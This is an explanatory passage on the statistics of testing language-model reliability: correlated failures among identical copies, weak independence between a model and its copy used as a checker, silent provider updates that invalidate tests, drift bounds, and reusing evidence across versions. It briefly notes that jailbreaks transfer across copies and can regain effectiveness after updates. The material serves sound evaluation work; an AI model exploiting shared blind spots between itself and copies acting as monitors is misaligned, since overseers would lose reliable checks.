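The average number of failures among a model's users is the same whether or not their failures are independent, but the spread can differ greatly. If N users each send one independently drawn prompt to a model with failure probability p, the failures are independent, and the number of failures has a mean of Np and a variance of Np(1 − p).

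In the second case, all N users send the same randomly drawn prompt to a model that either always or never fails on it. The number of failures is N × X, where X is 1 if the prompt is a bad one and 0 if it is not. The mean is still Np, but the variance is N²p(1 − p), because multiplying X by N multiplies its variance by N². The table compares the two cases for 10,000 users and a p of 1%.

| | Separate demands | One shared prompt |
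|---|---|---|
| Mean number of failures | 100 | 100 |
| Variance | 99 | 990,000 |
| Standard deviation | About 10 | About 995 |
| Chance of no failures | Practically zero | 99% |
| Chance that all 10,000 users see a failure | Practically zero | 1% |

If the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same prompt, the variance lies between these two values. It equals Np(1 − p) times the design effect, 1 + (N − 1)ρ, where all the users form one cluster.

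Results for separately made devices can stay close to the first column even when all the devices face the same conditions. If 10,000 heaters go through the same cold night and each has a 1% chance of failing from its own defect, about 100 will fail. A design fault shared by all the heaters would push the result towards the second column, and copies of a model share every fault in its weights in the same way.

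Chatbot users' prompts can overlap heavily. An app may wrap every customer's text in the same instructions, a news event may prompt thousands of people to ask the same question, and a jailbreak that works on one copy will work about as often on all the others. A test on random prompts that finds no failures puts an upper limit on the plausible average failure rate, but not on how many failures could occur together. A provider that has to handle complaints or pay compensation needs to know both. However, a provider can correct a shared fault in all the copies it hosts at once, whereas a heater manufacturer has to recall every heater.

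Identical copies are also poor checks on one another because they tend to fail on the same prompts. If a model has a failure rate (p) of 5% and an intra-cluster correlation (ρ) of 0.5, two copies will both fail on p² + ρp(1 − p), or 2.6%, of prompts. That is about ten times the 0.25% (p²) expected if two checkers with the same failure rate failed independently.

A separately trained model may not help much either. If its failure rates were related to the first model's as closely as in Chang and colleagues' experiment, both would fail on 2.2% of prompts when trained with the same recipe and 2.1% when trained with different ones. In *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini call it unrealistic to assume that failures are independent even when designers of a safety system deliberately build the backup differently.

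These figures apply when both models answer the same prompt. A copy that reviews a finished answer may do better, because some errors are easier to spot than to avoid. A tester can check this, as with any judge, by giving the copy answers that are known failures.

### When a test result expires

A test result applies to the whole system that took the test, so a new system prompt, filter or tool can invalidate it even if the weights stay the same. Quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, can also invalidate it. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which two-bit weights appeared to make models more vulnerable than four-bit or eight-bit weights. Routing matters too, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests.

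Customers often cannot see such changes, because the model's name in their requests stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an attempt to detect them from outside. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers requested a single token from each of 189 model services at 10 providers and recorded the probabilities returned. They identified 37 suspected changes across 29 services at seven providers, so about 15% of the services seem to have changed at least once. However, the researchers had no record of real changes to check this against, and a shift in probabilities does not necessarily change any test result.

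Other tests found changes in behaviour. In an early and well-known case from 2023, researchers found large differences on several tasks between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 experiment that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

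Some providers offer dated model names meant to refer to one fixed version. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an apparent change even in one of these, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The model evaluated an AI agent that adapts to feedback, and the researchers measured how strongly its verdicts influenced the agent. The influence averaged 1.18 in eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June.

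The researchers think a silent update is the only plausible explanation. Eight exact zeros could also come from a fault elsewhere in the set-up, although the procedure and the model's name had not changed. If the researchers are right, a test can stop being valid because the judge has changed, even when the model under test has not.

*Silent Updates* (2026) points out that after an unannounced update, the system described in a provider's compliance documents may differ from the one customers use. Zhao recommends that a reliability claim name the exact version of the service, set a review date and list the changes that require a new test. The judge and its scoring rules should have their own version numbers, so that a change in measurement is not mistaken for a change in the service.

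### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Repeating a 59-prompt test after every update is usually practical, but a stricter bound of 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure. A provider that updates its model every month would like to reuse some of the trials from the old version. To do so, it has to make an assumption about how the two versions are related, because an update could in principle break every response.

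The link is strongest when the change can affect only some demands. If a shop adds a filter that intervenes in 2% of conversations and leaves the rest unchanged, p can rise by at most two percentage points. That limit may not hold for a new tool that the model uses in 2% of conversations, because the tool's description usually appears in every prompt and can affect responses that don't use the tool.

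When a change can affect everything, the provider can measure how often the versions differ. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model services, defines a drift statistic D as the share of requests on which two consecutive versions produce different outcomes, such as answering or declining to answer. If the outcome is a pass or a failure, then

p(new) ≤ p(old) + D.

This holds because whenever the new version fails on a demand, either the old version also failed or the two outcomes differ. *RADE* cautions that D misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same, so the tester still has to judge whether each answer is correct.

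The inequality saves less work than it seems to, because the tester still has to estimate D on demands drawn from the operational profile. If 299 demands produce no difference, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that D is below 1%. If the tester instead judged the new version's 299 responses directly and found no failures, they could conclude with the same confidence that p is below 1%, without using the old test.

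Comparing the responses of two versions is worthwhile mainly when it takes much less work than judging them. For example, a program can check whether two pieces of medical advice are identical word for word, while judging the advice takes a doctor. But an unchanged model can give different responses too. In the 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same version gave differing answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

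Regulators often rely on a judgement that the new system is no worse than the old. American rules for medical devices call this "substantial equivalence", and French railway law has a similar requirement. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much such a judgement is worth. If the old system's failure probability is known to be p(old), and the assessor has confidence c that the new system is no worse, the expected failure probability of the new system is at most

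1 − (1 − p(old)) × c.

In the worst case, the new system matches the old one exactly if the assessor is right and fails on every demand if the assessor is wrong. If the old system's probability of failure on a demand, p(old), is 0.1%, the new system's worst-case probability is 1.1% when the assessor is 99% confident and 5.1% when the assessor is 95% confident. Doubt about the update accounts for most of that risk, despite the old system's excellent record.

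Even an assessor who is certain that a new system is no worse than the old one cannot reuse their beliefs about the old system's failure rate for the new one. Suppose the old system was equally likely to be faultless or to fail on 10% of demands, and the new one fails on 0% or 1% in those two cases. After 59 clean trials of the new system, an assessor who started from the old beliefs would expect a failure rate of 0.02%, because a system that fails 10% of the time would almost never pass all 59. The correct figure is 0.36%, because a system that fails 1% of the time has a 55% chance of passing them all. Littlewood and colleagues therefore warn that reusing the old beliefs gives optimistic predictions.

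*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much old trials count relative to new ones. In its example, a self-driving car has driven without failure in winter, and an assessor must judge whether it meets a target of at most one failure in 1,000 traffic scenarios in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate.

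Under these assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 clean summer ones, and each additional winter scenario adds less. The car's software stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates for future work. An assessor may find it harder to justify 90% confidence that a retrained model is no worse than the original.

Evidence is mixed on whether successive language models behave alike. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusals varied less within a family of models than between families. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, for example, the rate of unsafe output on one benchmark stayed below 0.12%. But *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more.

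Results on individual prompts can also change while the average stays stable. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, repeating the safety training in a different order left the pattern of failures almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.984. Yet a quarter of the jailbreaks that worked at least nine times in ten on one model fell below that rate on its near-copy. Some of these drops may be due to chance, since each rate came from at most 20 responses. Jailbreaks can become more effective in the same way, so after every update a provider should retest the ones it has already blocked, even if the overall failure rate has barely changed.
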